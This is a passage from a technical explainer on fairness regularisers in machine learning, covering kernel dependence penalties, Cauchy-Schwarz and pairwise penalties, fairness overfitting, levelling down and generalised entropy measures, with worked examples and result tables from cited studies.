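where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' shares of the dataset. Small groups therefore reduce it sharply. For the same MMD, HSIC is almost eight times smaller with a 10% minority than with equal groups.

If the kernel for the score is also a simple product, HSIC is the square of the covariance, which is 0 for P and 0.25 for Q. *Fair Kernel Learning* (2017) uses this version in its linear model. In *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues also focus on this version because it connects conveniently to Gaussian processes, probabilistic models that also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. They acknowledge that it would miss a case where men and women have the same mean predicted income but the top 10% of predicted earners all have the same gender.

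Li and colleagues also warn that the value of HSIC depends strongly on the kernel and the scale of the data, so comparing degrees of dependence requires normalising it first. They propose a normalised version that is less sensitive to the kernel's settings.

Dependence on the kernel is less of a problem in training. *FairSplit* (2026) finds that an HSIC penalty on CelebA images cuts the acceptance gap by 53% to 65% at every Gaussian bandwidth from 2 to 10. A sharply peaked Laplacian kernel cuts it by 33% at the same penalty weight. All of these penalties reduce the gap, but their values are not comparable with one another.

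### Bias in small batches

The first section mentioned that small samples exaggerate unfairness. With MMD we can see exactly why. The naive estimate averages similarity over all pairs within a group, including each person's pair with themselves, for which the similarity is always 1. Those pairs make up 1/n of the total in a group of n people. If κ is the expected similarity of two different people from the same group, then on average

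$$\text{naive estimate} = \text{true MMD}^2 + \frac{1-\kappa_A}{n_A} + \frac{1-\kappa_B}{n_B}.$$

Suppose half the people in each group score 1 and half score −1, so the true value is zero. With a bandwidth of 1, the average estimate is 0.43 for batches with two people from each group and 0.017 for batches with fifty from each. In the small batches, a perfectly fair classifier looks almost as unfair as Q. Training can then lower the estimate by making scores within each group more alike, which reduces the bias without making the groups more equal.

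Leaving out the self-pairs and dividing by n(n − 1) instead of n² makes the estimate right on average, although a single batch can still be far off. For example, a batch with scores of 1 and −1 in each group gives −0.86, but a true squared distance can't be negative. The same correction works for the squared L² distance, which is also an average over pairs.

The corrected formula requires at least two people from each group, so Rychener and colleagues keep adding people to a batch until it has them. This creates a new bias because whether a batch grows depends on who is already in it. They reweight the prediction losses to compensate. On a fixed dataset, a developer can avoid this problem by drawing a set number of people from each group.

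In a synthetic test with data that changed over time, the uncorrected method stopped improving after about 500 examples with batches of 4. With batches of 50, it learned more slowly but was still improving after 4,000 examples. On a dataset about drug use, the uncorrected method's accuracy and fairness depended heavily on batch size, while the corrected method gave similar results at every size.

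A developer can also use large batches. *fairret* (2023) measures how the average value of a different fairness penalty changes with batch size on one unfair classifier. With batches of about 1,024 people or more, the average closely matches the penalty's value on the full test set of 39,133. With very small batches, the average is mostly meaningless because some groups are missing.

Rychener and colleagues also compared their L² penalty with the covariance constraint, using linear classifiers on four datasets. They plotted accuracy against the Kolmogorov distance and measured the area under the curve (larger is better). Their penalty did better on the drug data (0.81 against 0.67), Communities and Crime (0.81 against 0.79) and Adult (0.82 against 0.80), but worse on COMPAS (0.61 against 0.63). Because they trained with one distance and evaluated with another, these results are better evidence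 than a low value of the penalty would be.

### The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, ask what properties make a good fairness penalty. They want it to give tight bounds on unfairness in new data, to be robust to differences in scale, and to work for predictions with any distribution. Their proposal is the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence. If p and q are the densities of the two groups' predictions, it is

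$$D_{CS} = -\ln \frac{\left(\int p\,q\right)^2}{\int p^2 \int q^2}.$$

The estimate uses the same three mean similarities as MMD but takes their logarithms first:

$$D_{CS} = \ln(\text{within A}) + \ln(\text{within B}) - 2\ln(\text{between A and B}).$$

A kernel in effect represents each group as a vector. MMD is the straight-line distance between the two vectors, while the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence depends only on the angle between them.

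The divergence works for any distribution, so it has the third property. The argument for tight bounds is weaker. Liu, Chen and colleagues state that for bell-shaped distributions their divergence never exceeds the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is used to define mutual information. Their proof uses only half of their divergence, and the inequality fails when one group has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the other has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is then 3.42, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the first group to the second is 2.32. Even if the inequality held, it would guarantee only that a small Kullback-Leibler divergence means a small Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, and a developer who minimises the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence needs the converse.

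The divergence is robust to changes in the lengths of the two vectors, but not to changes in the scale of the scores. With a bandwidth of 1, the divergence is 3.19 for P and 1.26 for Q. With a bandwidth of 2, it is 0.34 for P and 0.75 for Q, so the order of P and Q reverses, as it does for MMD.

The experiments are more favourable. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained neural networks on Adult, COMPAS, two tasks from a newer US census survey (predicting income and travel time) and CelebA. The table gives results for three of the datasets from the conference version, *Fairness via Independence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Each cell shows the acceptance gap, then the gap among deserving people, both in percentage points.

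| Dataset and groups | No penalty | Mean difference | MMD | HSIC | Mutual information | Cauchy-Schwarz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.5, 8.4 | 1.3, 20.2 | 2.5, 17.5 | 2.7, 18.5 | 0.7, 12.5 | 2.4, 2.3 |
| Adult, race | 13.5, 9.3 | 2.5, 2.2 | 2.6, 3.3 | 7.9, 2.1 | 1.5, 0.9 | 2.2, 0.4 |
| COMPAS, sex | 13.2, 11.4 | 5.8, 6.8 | 3.1, 3.2 | 1.8, 2.6 | 3.9, 3.9 | 1.3, 0.4 |
| COMPAS, race | 17.2, 19.4 | 8.7, 7.0 | 4.4, 5.6 | 2.2, 2.7 | 5.6, 6.5 | 1.8, 1.5 |
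| Census income, sex | 10.3, 2.1 | 1.0, 5.4 | 2.5, 4.9 | 1.5, 5.0 | 0.4, 4.5 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| Census income, race | 10.1, 7.4 | 0.6, 4.5 | 1.5, 4.0 | 1.0, 2.8 | 0.4, 4.3 | 0.8, 1.4 |

The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty had the smallest acceptance gap only on COMPAS. Penalising mutual information gave a smaller gap on the other two datasets. But the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty had the smallest gap among deserving people in all six rows, and it lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points. On Adult with groups by sex, the other four penalties reduced the acceptance gap but widened the gap among deserving people.

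It isn't clear why the new penalty avoided this. Its formula doesn't use the labels, so it isn't designed to enforce equal opportunity. The comparison with MMD is also uneven, because Liu, Chen and colleagues applied MMD to the network's internal representations instead of its predictions.

Their tests of the kernel raise further doubts. On Adult with a bandwidth of 1, the Gaussian kernel had an accuracy of 84.7% and an acceptance gap of 5.6 points in one test, but 24.8% and 3.4 points in another with what appears to be the same setting. Since 24.8% is the share of high earners in the data, the second model was probably accepting almost everyone. At bandwidths from 5 to 20, the gap was between 16 and 22 points, no better than without a penalty. The 2025 version gives 10 as an example of the bandwidths used in the main experiments, but the gap at 10 was 20.3 points in this test and 2.4 in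 the main results. It also says the main experiments used the median rule. Until someone explains these differences, the figures in the table are weak evidence that the penalty is reliable.

### Penalties on pairs of people

MMD compares pairs within each group as well as pairs across groups. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, use only the cross-group pairs. They focus mainly on models that predict a number, such as the length of a prison sentence, and want people with similar true outcomes to get similar predictions, so they give each pair a weight $d(y_i, y_j)$ that is larger when the two labels are closer. The weight is $e^{-(y_i-y_j)^2}$ for numerical labels, and for yes-or-no labels it is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise.

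The group form averages the weighted differences and then squares the result:

$$R_{\text{group}} = \left(\frac{1}{n_A n_B}\sum_{i \in A}\sum_{j \in B} d(y_i,y_j)\,\big(f(x_i)-f(x_j)\big)\right)^{2}.$$

The individual form squares each difference before averaging:

$$R_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{n_A n_B}\sum_{i \in A}\sum_{j \in B} d(y_i,y_j)\,\big(f(x_i)-f(x_j)\big)^{2}.$$

In the group form, but not the individual form, favouring A in one pair can offset favouring B in another. Both forms are convex for linear models.

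Since P and Q have no labels, we can set every weight to 1. The group form is then the squared difference in mean scores, which is 0 for P and 4 for Q. It has all the weaknesses of the covariance. The individual form averages the squared score differences over the 16 cross-group pairs. In P, 15 pairs differ by 2 and one differs by 6, so the average is (15 × 4 + 36)/16 = 6. In Q, four pairs differ by 4, four by 6, four by 2 and four by 0, so the average is 14. Both forms therefore rate Q, the fair classifier, as more unfair than P.

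With equal weights, the individual form splits into three parts:

$$R_{\text{ind}} = (m_A - m_B)^2 + \text{variance in A} + \text{variance in B}.$$

For P this is 0 + 3 + 3, and for Q it is 4 + 9 + 1. Only the first term in each sum compares the groups. The individual form is zero only when everyone gets the same score. If both groups have scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1, their distributions are identical and every distance earlier in this section is zero, but the individual form is 2. MMD is zero here because its within-group terms cancel the ordinary variation between people.

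Label weights reduce the problem without removing it. If the two people who score 1 in each of these identical groups are the deserving ones, every pair with matching labels has equal scores, and the penalty falls to zero. But if one deserving person in each group scores 1 and the other −1, and the same is true of the undeserving, the penalty is 1, although the model still treats the two groups equally and is only less accurate. Berk and colleagues recognise that their penalties could look like "an unusual proxy for standard accuracy", since they are small for any perfect model. They reply that perfect models almost never exist, and that between two models of similar accuracy, the penalties are lower for the one that treats similar people alike.

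Label weights do not prevent cancellation in the group form either, because a model can favour A among deserving people and B among undeserving people. Berk and colleagues therefore add a hybrid form for yes-or-no labels, which computes the average difference separately for each label, squares the two differences and adds them. Keeping only the term for deserving people gives the square of Donini and colleagues' difference in means.

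Any constant prediction makes all three penalties zero, and in the experiments the models approached the best constant as λ grew. The group form does not require a constant prediction, since equal weighted means are enough to make it zero. The ordinary regulariser probably contributed, because cross-validation chose a stronger one as λ increased.

### The price of fairness

Berk and colleagues wanted to compare the cost of fairness across six datasets, but the penalty's scale differed greatly from one to another. Their solution is to measure both error and unfairness relative to the model that training produces without any fairness penalty. If that model is $f^*$, the price of fairness at level α is

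$$\text{PoF}(\alpha) = \frac{\text{lowest error of any model with } R(f) \le \alpha\,R(f^*)}{\text{error of } f^*}.$$

A price of 1.1 at α = 0.25 means that cutting the penalty to a quarter of its original value raises the error by 10%. The group penalty is the square of the average weighted difference, so cutting the penalty to a quarter halves that difference. Multiplying the penalty by a constant does not change the price, so the price does not depend on the arbitrary units described in the first section.

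As the limit on unfairness tightened, error rose only slightly on COMPAS and a dataset of prison sentences, but steadily on Communities and Crime and the law-student data. These results show how much error increases when unfairness is reduced from each dataset's own starting level, which can differ greatly between datasets.

Suppose the unconstrained models for two datasets both have an error of 0.20, but the first has a penalty of 4 and the second 0.04. At α = 0.25, the penalties must fall to 1 and 0.01. If the errors rise to 0.22 and 0.24, the prices are 1.1 and 1.2. The price of fairness is higher on the second dataset, although its unconstrained model already had a penalty 25 times smaller than that of the first dataset's constrained model. Berk and colleagues warn that the price can be higher in one case even when the absolute unfairness is lower both before and after the constraint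 is applied.

The error in the denominator has a similar effect. A constraint that raises the error from 0.01 to 0.02 has a price of 2, while one that raises it from 0.20 to 0.21 has a price of 1.05. Better features can therefore increase the price by reducing the original error, even if the constraint raises the error by the same amount as before.

With the individual form, the price of fairness can exceed 1 even when there is no inequality between the groups. Suppose two groups have identical distributions of features and outcomes, all pairs have equal weights, and a linear model explains half of the variation in outcomes. The model gives both groups the same distribution of predictions, so the penalty consists entirely of variation within the groups. Cutting the penalty to a quarter requires moving every prediction halfway towards the average, which raises the mean squared error by 25%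 and makes the price of fairness 1.25.

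## What a low penalty says about a trained model

A low penalty is weaker evidence of fairness when a model has been trained to minimise it, because the model can lower the penalty without treating the groups more equally on new cases. A large network can reach zero by memorising its training data, and any model can reach zero by giving everyone the same score. Some of these problems arise with any measure used as a training target, including the exact acceptance gap.

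### Memorised data and the MinDiff penalty

A network that has memorised its training data predicts those data perfectly, so it satisfies equal opportunity on them, though it may not on new data. A penalty for violating equal opportunity then no longer affects training.

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, tested this with MinDiff, a TensorFlow penalty equal to the maximum mean discrepancy between the two groups' scores among deserving people. The task was to tell from a CelebA photograph whether someone has blond hair. Only 6% of the blond people are men, and ordinary networks miss blond men far more often than blond women.

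In a small network that could not fit the training data perfectly, MinDiff cut the difference in miss rates on test data from 48.8 to 37.1 percentage points. In a network about thirteen times as wide, the difference went from 42.5 to 41.6 points, a change within the margin of error. The difference on the training data fell to zero once the large network memorised the labels.

If the correct acceptance rate differs between groups, a network that makes no mistakes still has an acceptance gap, so its demographic parity penalty does not fall to zero.

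The remedy is to stop the network from memorising. Veldanda and colleagues tried early stopping, which ends training when the loss on separate validation data starts to rise, and flooding, which reverses the direction of training whenever the prediction loss falls below a set level. They then gave each group its own threshold, chosen to keep the difference in miss rates within 10 points, and measured test error. For the widest network, test error was 5.8% without MinDiff, 6.1% with it, and 4.7% with MinDiff plus either early stopping or flooding.

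Their main comparison doesn't include a network trained with early stopping alone, so some of the improvement may come from early stopping rather than MinDiff. However, raising MinDiff's weight from 0.5 to 1.5 in the early-stopped network lowered the error from 5.5% to 4.7%, which suggests that the penalty helped. The stopping rule also mattered. The error was 6.8% when the rule used the sum of prediction loss and penalty instead of the prediction loss alone. No single remedy worked best everywhere, and flooding helped little on a second dataset, which contained bird photographs.

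### Chest X-rays and faces

Penalised networks can also look less fair than ordinary ones on new data. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. They compared its performance for men and women using AUC, the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. Their penalties targeted the difference in average loss, the differences in error rates ("equalised odds") or the ratio of acceptance rates ("disparate impact"). The table shows the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

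| Penalty | Training data | Validation data (about 45,000 X-rays) | Test data (234 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Disparate impact | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

On the test data, the equalised odds penalty nearly doubled the difference in AUC. But 234 X-rays are too few to measure that difference precisely, especially for a rare condition. On the much larger validation set, the network trained with this penalty did no worse than the ordinary one. The results are good evidence that the equalised odds and disparate impact penalties did not help, but weak evidence that they did harm.

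The choice of new data matters too. Cherepanova and colleagues changed the training of a face recognition network so that it separated women's faces more widely from one another. On new photographs of people in the training set, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points. On photographs of people outside the training set, it rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points. A developer therefore needs to evaluate fairness on data that differ from the training data in the same way as the cases the model will be used on.

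### Fairness overfitting since 2025

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measure the problem directly. They subtract the gap between the groups' average predictions on the training data from the expected gap on a new sample of the same size. Small samples exaggerate both gaps, so the difference mainly reflects overfitting. On the COMPAS dataset, they found fairness overfitting in ordinary networks and in networks trained with each of three penalties. It was worst with little data, and a penalty sometimes doubled it.

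They also prove limits on how large this difference can be. In the simplest version, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ people in the two groups and $n$ in total,

$$\text{expected difference} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_A+2}+\frac{1}{n_B+2}\right)^{2} I},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the trained model and the features and groups of the people in the training data. If $I$ is one nat, the limit is 0.09 for two groups of 500, but 0.24 for groups of 900 and 100. A large network may retain far more than one nat, in which case this version guarantees nothing. Laakom and colleagues derive tighter versions from the model's predictions.

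Since the limit is lowest when the groups are equal in size, they tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 people from COMPAS and sex as the group, this cut the gap on test data from 0.026 to 0.003 for a penalty on the difference in average predictions, and from 0.098 to 0.008 for an HSIC penalty. For the prejudice remover, the gap fell only from 0.136 to 0.126.

Less overfitting probably doesn't fully explain the effect of balancing. Without balancing, the HSIC network's test gap was about 0.10 with both 250 and 2,500 people, although overfitting should shrink with more data. HSIC also contains a factor that is largest when the groups are the same size, so balancing the batches effectively raises the penalty weight.

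Hard constraints do not remove the problem either. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) predicted income from US census data for Virginia and limited how far the average loss in each of five marital-status groups could differ from the mean across groups. A network trained with a penalty met every limit on the training data but eventually broke the limit for divorced people on the test data. Three algorithms with hard constraints performed about as well overall and were easier to tune. On Oklahoma data, however, two constrained algorithms that met the limit in training drifted away from equal losses on the test data. Kliachkin and colleagues also point out that no existing algorithm is guaranteed to solve such constrained problems for neural networks.

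*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, November 2026) shows that a model's fairness on its training data can be an unreliable guide to its fairness on new data even if the model reveals little about people's groups. The paper's guarantee also limits how much the model retains about people's other features. Choosing among saved versions of a model, or deciding when to stop training, counts towards this limit if the choice depends on another look at the data.

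If a developer uses validation data to decide when to stop training, those data are no longer new, so the fairness figure should come from a third dataset that played no part in training or selection. The same applies if the training target is the exact acceptance gap or an axiomatic measure, because overfitting does not depend on how researchers derived the measure.

### Lowering the penalty by making results worse

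Any penalty that only compares the groups is zero when a model gives everyone the same score, and random decisions give both groups the same acceptance rate on average. A model can therefore reduce these measures of unfairness by making its predictions less useful.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues found that this happens in practice (*Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, 2022). They trained networks to recognise 13 attributes in CelebA photographs, such as glasses and smiles, with sex as the group. Their penalty was the squared difference between the groups' mean scores among people who have the attribute. The table gives averages over the 13 attributes, in percent. The true positive rate is the share of people with the attribute whom the network recognises, and the last column gives the lower of the two groups' accuracies.

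| Training | True positive rate, better group | True positive rate, worse group | Difference | Accuracy, worse group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 73.9 | 61.3 | 12.5 | 90.1 |
| Penalty | 56.1 | 52.3 | 3.8 | 87.9 |

The penalty removed more than two-thirds of the difference, but the rate fell by 9 points even in the group that was already worse off. Most of the other methods tested also reduced the difference and lowered accuracy in both groups. True positive rates changed less consistently, and one method raised them in both groups.

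Zietlow and colleagues trace the problem to memorisation. If a network makes almost no errors on its training data, the groups' error rates on new data differ because the network generalises less well to one of them. A penalty computed on the training data cannot measure that difference. The penalty can still disturb training enough to make the network less accurate for every group, which may bring the error rates closer together.

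Levelling down means achieving equality by lowering the results of the better-off group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that this is often the most accurate way to satisfy a parity condition, so it can happen even when training works perfectly. Suppose a bank accepts nine of ten deserving people in group A and five of ten in group B. Rejecting four more deserving people in A would equalise the rates and add four errors. Accepting four more deserving people in B would correct four errors, but if ten undeserving people with similar scores also got loans, total errors would rise by six. Both changes would reduce the equal opportunity gap to zero, but training that minimises errors would lead to the rejections in A.

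This weakness affects every measure based only on differences between groups. The usual response is to report each group's error rates. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its accuracy in the worst-performing group and collecting more data for that group. They warn against using the lowest true positive rate instead, because a classifier that accepts everyone maximises it.

They also show that levelling down is avoidable. They used an image generator to create extra training photographs for whichever group had the lowest accuracy on separate data. With four groups defined by sex and by whether the person had the attribute, the lowest group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the difference in true positive rates fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. With two groups defined by sex alone, a similar method slightly raised the lowest accuracy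 but widened the difference in true positive rates from 12.5 to 14.3 points, so whether the model improved depends on which of the two measures is used.

### Disparities on other attributes

Equalising results between men and women can create a difference between young and old people. Suppose there are equal numbers of young men, old men, young women and old women, and a classifier accepts 60% of each group of men and 40% of each group of women. The acceptance gap is 20 points by sex and zero by age. Raising the rate for young women to 80% closes the gap by sex, but the classifier now accepts 70% of young people and 50% of old people.

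In the X-ray experiment, the equal-loss penalty cut the difference in AUC between men and women for one lung condition from 0.088 to 0.016, but the differences between age groups grew. This evidence is weak because the 234 X-rays include few people from each age group.

The face recognition experiment provides stronger evidence. Cherepanova and colleagues used a dataset labelled by race to test the network with wider separation between women's faces. Its accuracy was 4.6 points lower than the ordinary network's for Asian faces, which already had the lowest accuracy, but only 2.6 points lower for Indian faces, which had the highest. The accuracy gap between these two groups grew from 4.5 to 6.5 points.

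A developer can check for such shifts by computing error rates for other attributes and their combinations, but cannot check every combination. The software that Kliachkin and colleagues released can define up to 5.7 billion subgroups in US census data, many times the country's population. Any measure that uses a fixed list of groups has this limitation.

### The best decision under a penalty

Even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, a penalty can change which decisions are best. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (Finocchiaro, 2024) studies when this happens. In property elicitation, a loss "elicits" the rule that gives the best decision for each probability of an outcome. If the loss counts errors, the rule is to accept anyone whose probability of deserving acceptance is above one half. Adding a penalty that compares groups can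 make the best decision for one person depend on other people's probabilities.

Take one person from each group, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and let $t_i$ be 1 if the classifier accepts person $i$ and 0 if it rejects them. With a demographic parity penalty, the objective is

$$\text{expected error rate} + \lambda\,|t_1 - t_2|.$$

Accepting only the first person gives $\tfrac12(1-p_1)+\tfrac12 p_2+\lambda$, and rejecting both gives $\tfrac12 p_1 + \tfrac12 p_2$, so accepting only the first is better than rejecting both when $p_1 > \tfrac12+\lambda$. Similarly, it is better than accepting both when $p_2 < \tfrac12-\lambda$. If $p_1 \ge p_2$ and either condition fails, the best choice is to treat both people alike, accepting both if $p_1+p_2$ is above 1 and rejecting both if it is below 1. The table uses λ = 0.25.

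| $p_1$, $p_2$ | Best decision without the penalty | Best decision with the penalty | Remaining penalty, before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6 | Accept both | Accept both | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.4 | Accept only the first | Accept both | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.3 | Accept only the first | Reject both | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | Accept only the first | Accept only the first | 1 |

The final penalty is zero in the first three rows, but for different reasons. In the first row the penalty changed nothing, in the second it helped the second person, and in the third it harmed the first person without helping anyone. The third row is a case of levelling down, and no amount of extra data would prevent it. In the last row, the penalty stays at its maximum even though training has found the best solution.

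Finocchiaro proves that, under some technical assumptions, a penalty leaves the best decisions unchanged for every possible set of probabilities only if it is constant or, on its own, has the same best decisions as the loss. The demographic parity penalty does not meet this condition because accepting everyone always minimises it, even when everyone is unlikely to deserve acceptance.

A penalty that adds up each group's average prediction loss passes the test. It gives more weight to each person in a small group, but the best decision for each person does not change. The penalty can still matter because a simple model cannot make the best decision for everyone, and the weights affect which group has more errors. Unlike a penalty on the difference between groups, this one never falls when one group's results get worse and the other's stay the same. However, it does not require the groups to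 have equal losses.

A penalty's effect also depends on the data. In the German Credit data, 73% of applicants aged 25 or over and 58% of younger ones have the favourable outcome. Both rates are above one half, so a classifier that treats each applicant as an average member of their age group would accept everyone, with or without the penalty. Changing λ had little effect in Finocchiaro's experiments with linear models, so a low penalty value on these data is not evidence that the penalty worked.

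In a heart disease dataset, the rates are 75% for one sex and 45% for the other, so a penalty can change the decision for an average member. In the two-person calculation, this change occurs at a λ of about 0.05. In the experiment, where the loss has weight 1 − λ, accuracy began to drop only when λ rose above 0.3. The calculation is therefore only a rough guide to real groups, whose members' probabilities vary.

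### Failures specific to the stand-in

Overfitting, levelling down and new disparities on other attributes can all occur even when training targets the exact acceptance gap. A penalty-derived measure can also be low when the decisions are unequal on the same data used to compute it, as with the covariance for P. Penalties on the difference in average loss have the same problem. If all of group A's errors are wrongful acceptances and all of group B's are wrongful rejections, the groups can have the same average loss but very different acceptance rates.

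Kliachkin and colleagues found a case like this when they limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people in the Oklahoma data. The algorithm that met this limit most closely left an acceptance gap of about 19 percentage points on the training data, the same as ordinary training. Another algorithm met the limit less closely but reduced the gap to about 15 points.

The X-ray study has a weaker example. Cherepanova and colleagues also computed their penalties on the validation data during training. The difference in AUC on those data rose slightly, from 0.007 without a penalty to between 0.008 and 0.010 with one. Overfitting to the validation data cannot explain this, because it would have made that difference smaller. They conclude that the penalties are poor proxies for the difference in AUC.

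A developer can check whether the stand-in is the problem by computing the acceptance gap from the model's actual decisions on the training data. If the penalty is low but this gap is large, the stand-in is a poor approximation of the gap, and a steeper curve or a search that checks the true gap may help. If the gap is small on the training data but large on new data, the model has overfitted, and changing the stand-in will not fix this.

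## Measures derived from axioms about inequality

Computing the acceptance gap from a model's actual decisions avoids the errors of using a stand-in for them, but it does not justify choosing the gap over a ratio or another comparison. Speicher and colleagues look for a justification in economics, where researchers choose measures of income inequality by first stating which properties a good measure should have.

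They object that model-specific proxies cannot be used to compare models trained by different methods. Žliobaitė had described a similar problem in 2015, noting that results were hard to compare because papers often introduced a new measure of discrimination together with an algorithm that optimised it.

The covariance is an example, because it uses each person's distance from the decision boundary. A decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, has no such distance, so accuracy can be graphed against covariance for a linear classifier but not for a tree. But every classifier produces decisions, so a measure that needs only decisions and labels works for all of them.

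### Benefit functions

A benefit function gives each person a non-negative number for how good their outcome is, and unfairness is the inequality in these benefits. Different fairness conditions require different benefit functions. The table gives the main ones that Speicher and colleagues list, with a dash for people the calculation leaves out.

| Aim | Deserving, accepted | Undeserving, rejected | Undeserving, accepted | Deserving, rejected |
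|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal acceptance rates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal false positive rates | – | 1 | 0 | – |
| Equal opportunity | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| Fairness between individuals | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The last row is their own proposal. With $\hat y_i$ for the decision (1 for acceptance) and $y_i$ for the label (1 for deserving), it is

$$b_i = \hat y_i - y_i + 1.$$

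People who get what they deserve have a benefit of 1, those who get more have 2, and those who get less have 0.

This differs from an older idea of individual fairness, due to Dwork and colleagues, which requires similar people to receive similar decisions. A court that releases every defendant meets that requirement. So would a fair court that reversed all its decisions, releasing exactly the defendants who would break the terms of their release. For the reversed court, the new function assigns 0 to every deserving defendant and 2 to every undeserving one.

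### Six axioms

Speicher and colleagues want a measure of inequality with six properties.

- Anonymity: only the benefits matter, not who receives them. If one of two applicants gets a loan, the value is the same whichever one it is.
- Population invariance: copying everyone leaves the value unchanged. Benefits of 0 and 2 are as unequal as benefits of 0, 0, 2 and 2.
- Transfer principle: moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, lowers the value. Benefits of 0.5 and 1.5 are less unequal than 0 and 2.
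- Zero-normalisation: the value is zero when everyone has the same benefit, such as 1, 1 and 1.
- Scale invariance: multiplying every benefit by the same positive number leaves the value unchanged. Salaries are as unequal in cents as in euros.
- Subgroup decomposability: for any division into groups, the value is the sum of a part between groups and a part within them. If one group has benefits of 0 and 2 and the other has 1 and 1, the group means are equal and all of the inequality is within the first group.

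Many inequality measures have the first four properties. Decomposability is rarer, and the Gini index, probably the best-known measure of income inequality, lacks it.

### Generalised entropy

The generalised entropy indices have all six properties. For n people with mean benefit μ, and a constant α other than 0 or 1, the index is

$$E_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left(\frac{b_1^{\alpha}+\dots+b_n^{\alpha}}{n\,\mu^{\alpha}}-1\right).$$

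Speicher and colleagues use α = 2 in their experiments, which makes the index the variance of the benefits divided by 2μ². The index is still used as a fairness measure, for example in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026). The formula printed there has α(1 − α) in the denominator, which would make every non-zero value negative at α = 2.

The case for this family rests on a theorem by the economist Anthony Shorrocks, which requires decomposability as well as population and scale invariance. *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* (Jin, Gim and colleagues, 2022) lists decomposability among Shorrocks's seven axioms. Speicher and colleagues summarise the theorem as showing that no other differentiable family satisfies population and scale invariance, which is too strong because squaring any index in the family gives another differentiable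 measure with both properties. A reader who doesn't care about decomposability, which allows the total to be split into parts, therefore has less reason to choose this family.

The axioms also don't determine α, and the choice can change which classifier is rated fairer. Suppose one classifier wrongly rejects one person in ten, and another wrongly accepts three in ten. With $b_i = \hat y_i - y_i + 1$ and α = 2, they score 0.056 and 0.062, so the first is rated slightly fairer. With the Theil index, the limiting form for α = 1, they score 0.105 and 0.058, so the second is rated clearly fairer. A higher α makes the index more sensitive to differences among people with high benefits, so it puts relatively more weight on wrongful acceptances.

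### The ten-person example

The two classifiers described in the first section have the same largest difference in false positive rates, but different generalised entropy with α = 2. The table gives the ten people's benefits, computed from the formula, and the resulting index.

| Classifier | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total | Between groups | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
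| Second | 0, 2 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 1, 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Both classifiers have a mean benefit of 1. The squared benefits add up to 14 for the first, so its index is (14/10 − 1)/2 = 0.2, and to 16 for the second, which gives 0.3. (An illustration in the paper lists other benefits for the first classifier, which do not follow from the formula.)

To find the part between groups, we give everyone their group's mean benefit and compute the index again. With $p_g$ for a group's share of the population and $\mu_g$ for its mean benefit, the full split at α = 2 is

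$$E_2 = \underbrace{\tfrac12\sum_g p_g\left[\left(\tfrac{\mu_g}{\mu}\right)^2-1\right]}_{\text{between}} + \underbrace{\sum_g p_g\left(\tfrac{\mu_g}{\mu}\right)^2 E_2(\text{group } g)}_{\text{within}}.$$

The group means under the first classifier are 1, 1.25 and 0.75, so inequality between groups is 0.025 and the remaining 0.175 is within them. The second sum gives more weight to groups with higher means. Groups 2 and 3 have four members each, but their weights are 0.625 and 0.225, so inequality within group 2 counts almost three times as much as inequality within group 3.

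The second classifier has more inequality in total but none between groups, even though it wrongly accepts all the undeserving people in groups 1 and 3 and only a third of those in group 2. A group's mean benefit is 1 plus its acceptance rate minus its share of deserving people, so wrongful acceptances can offset wrongful rejections. Here the two kinds of error are equally common within each group, so every group's mean benefit is 1. Jin and colleagues use the term "equal benefit" when the difference between the frequencies of the two errors is the same in every group, and note that this is a weaker condition than requiring each kind of error to be equally common across groups.

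Choosing acceptance as the benefit reverses the between-group comparison of the two classifiers. The first classifier accepts half of every group, so its between-group part is zero. The second accepts 50%, 25% and 75% of the three groups, which gives a between-group part of 0.1.

### P, Q and the share between groups

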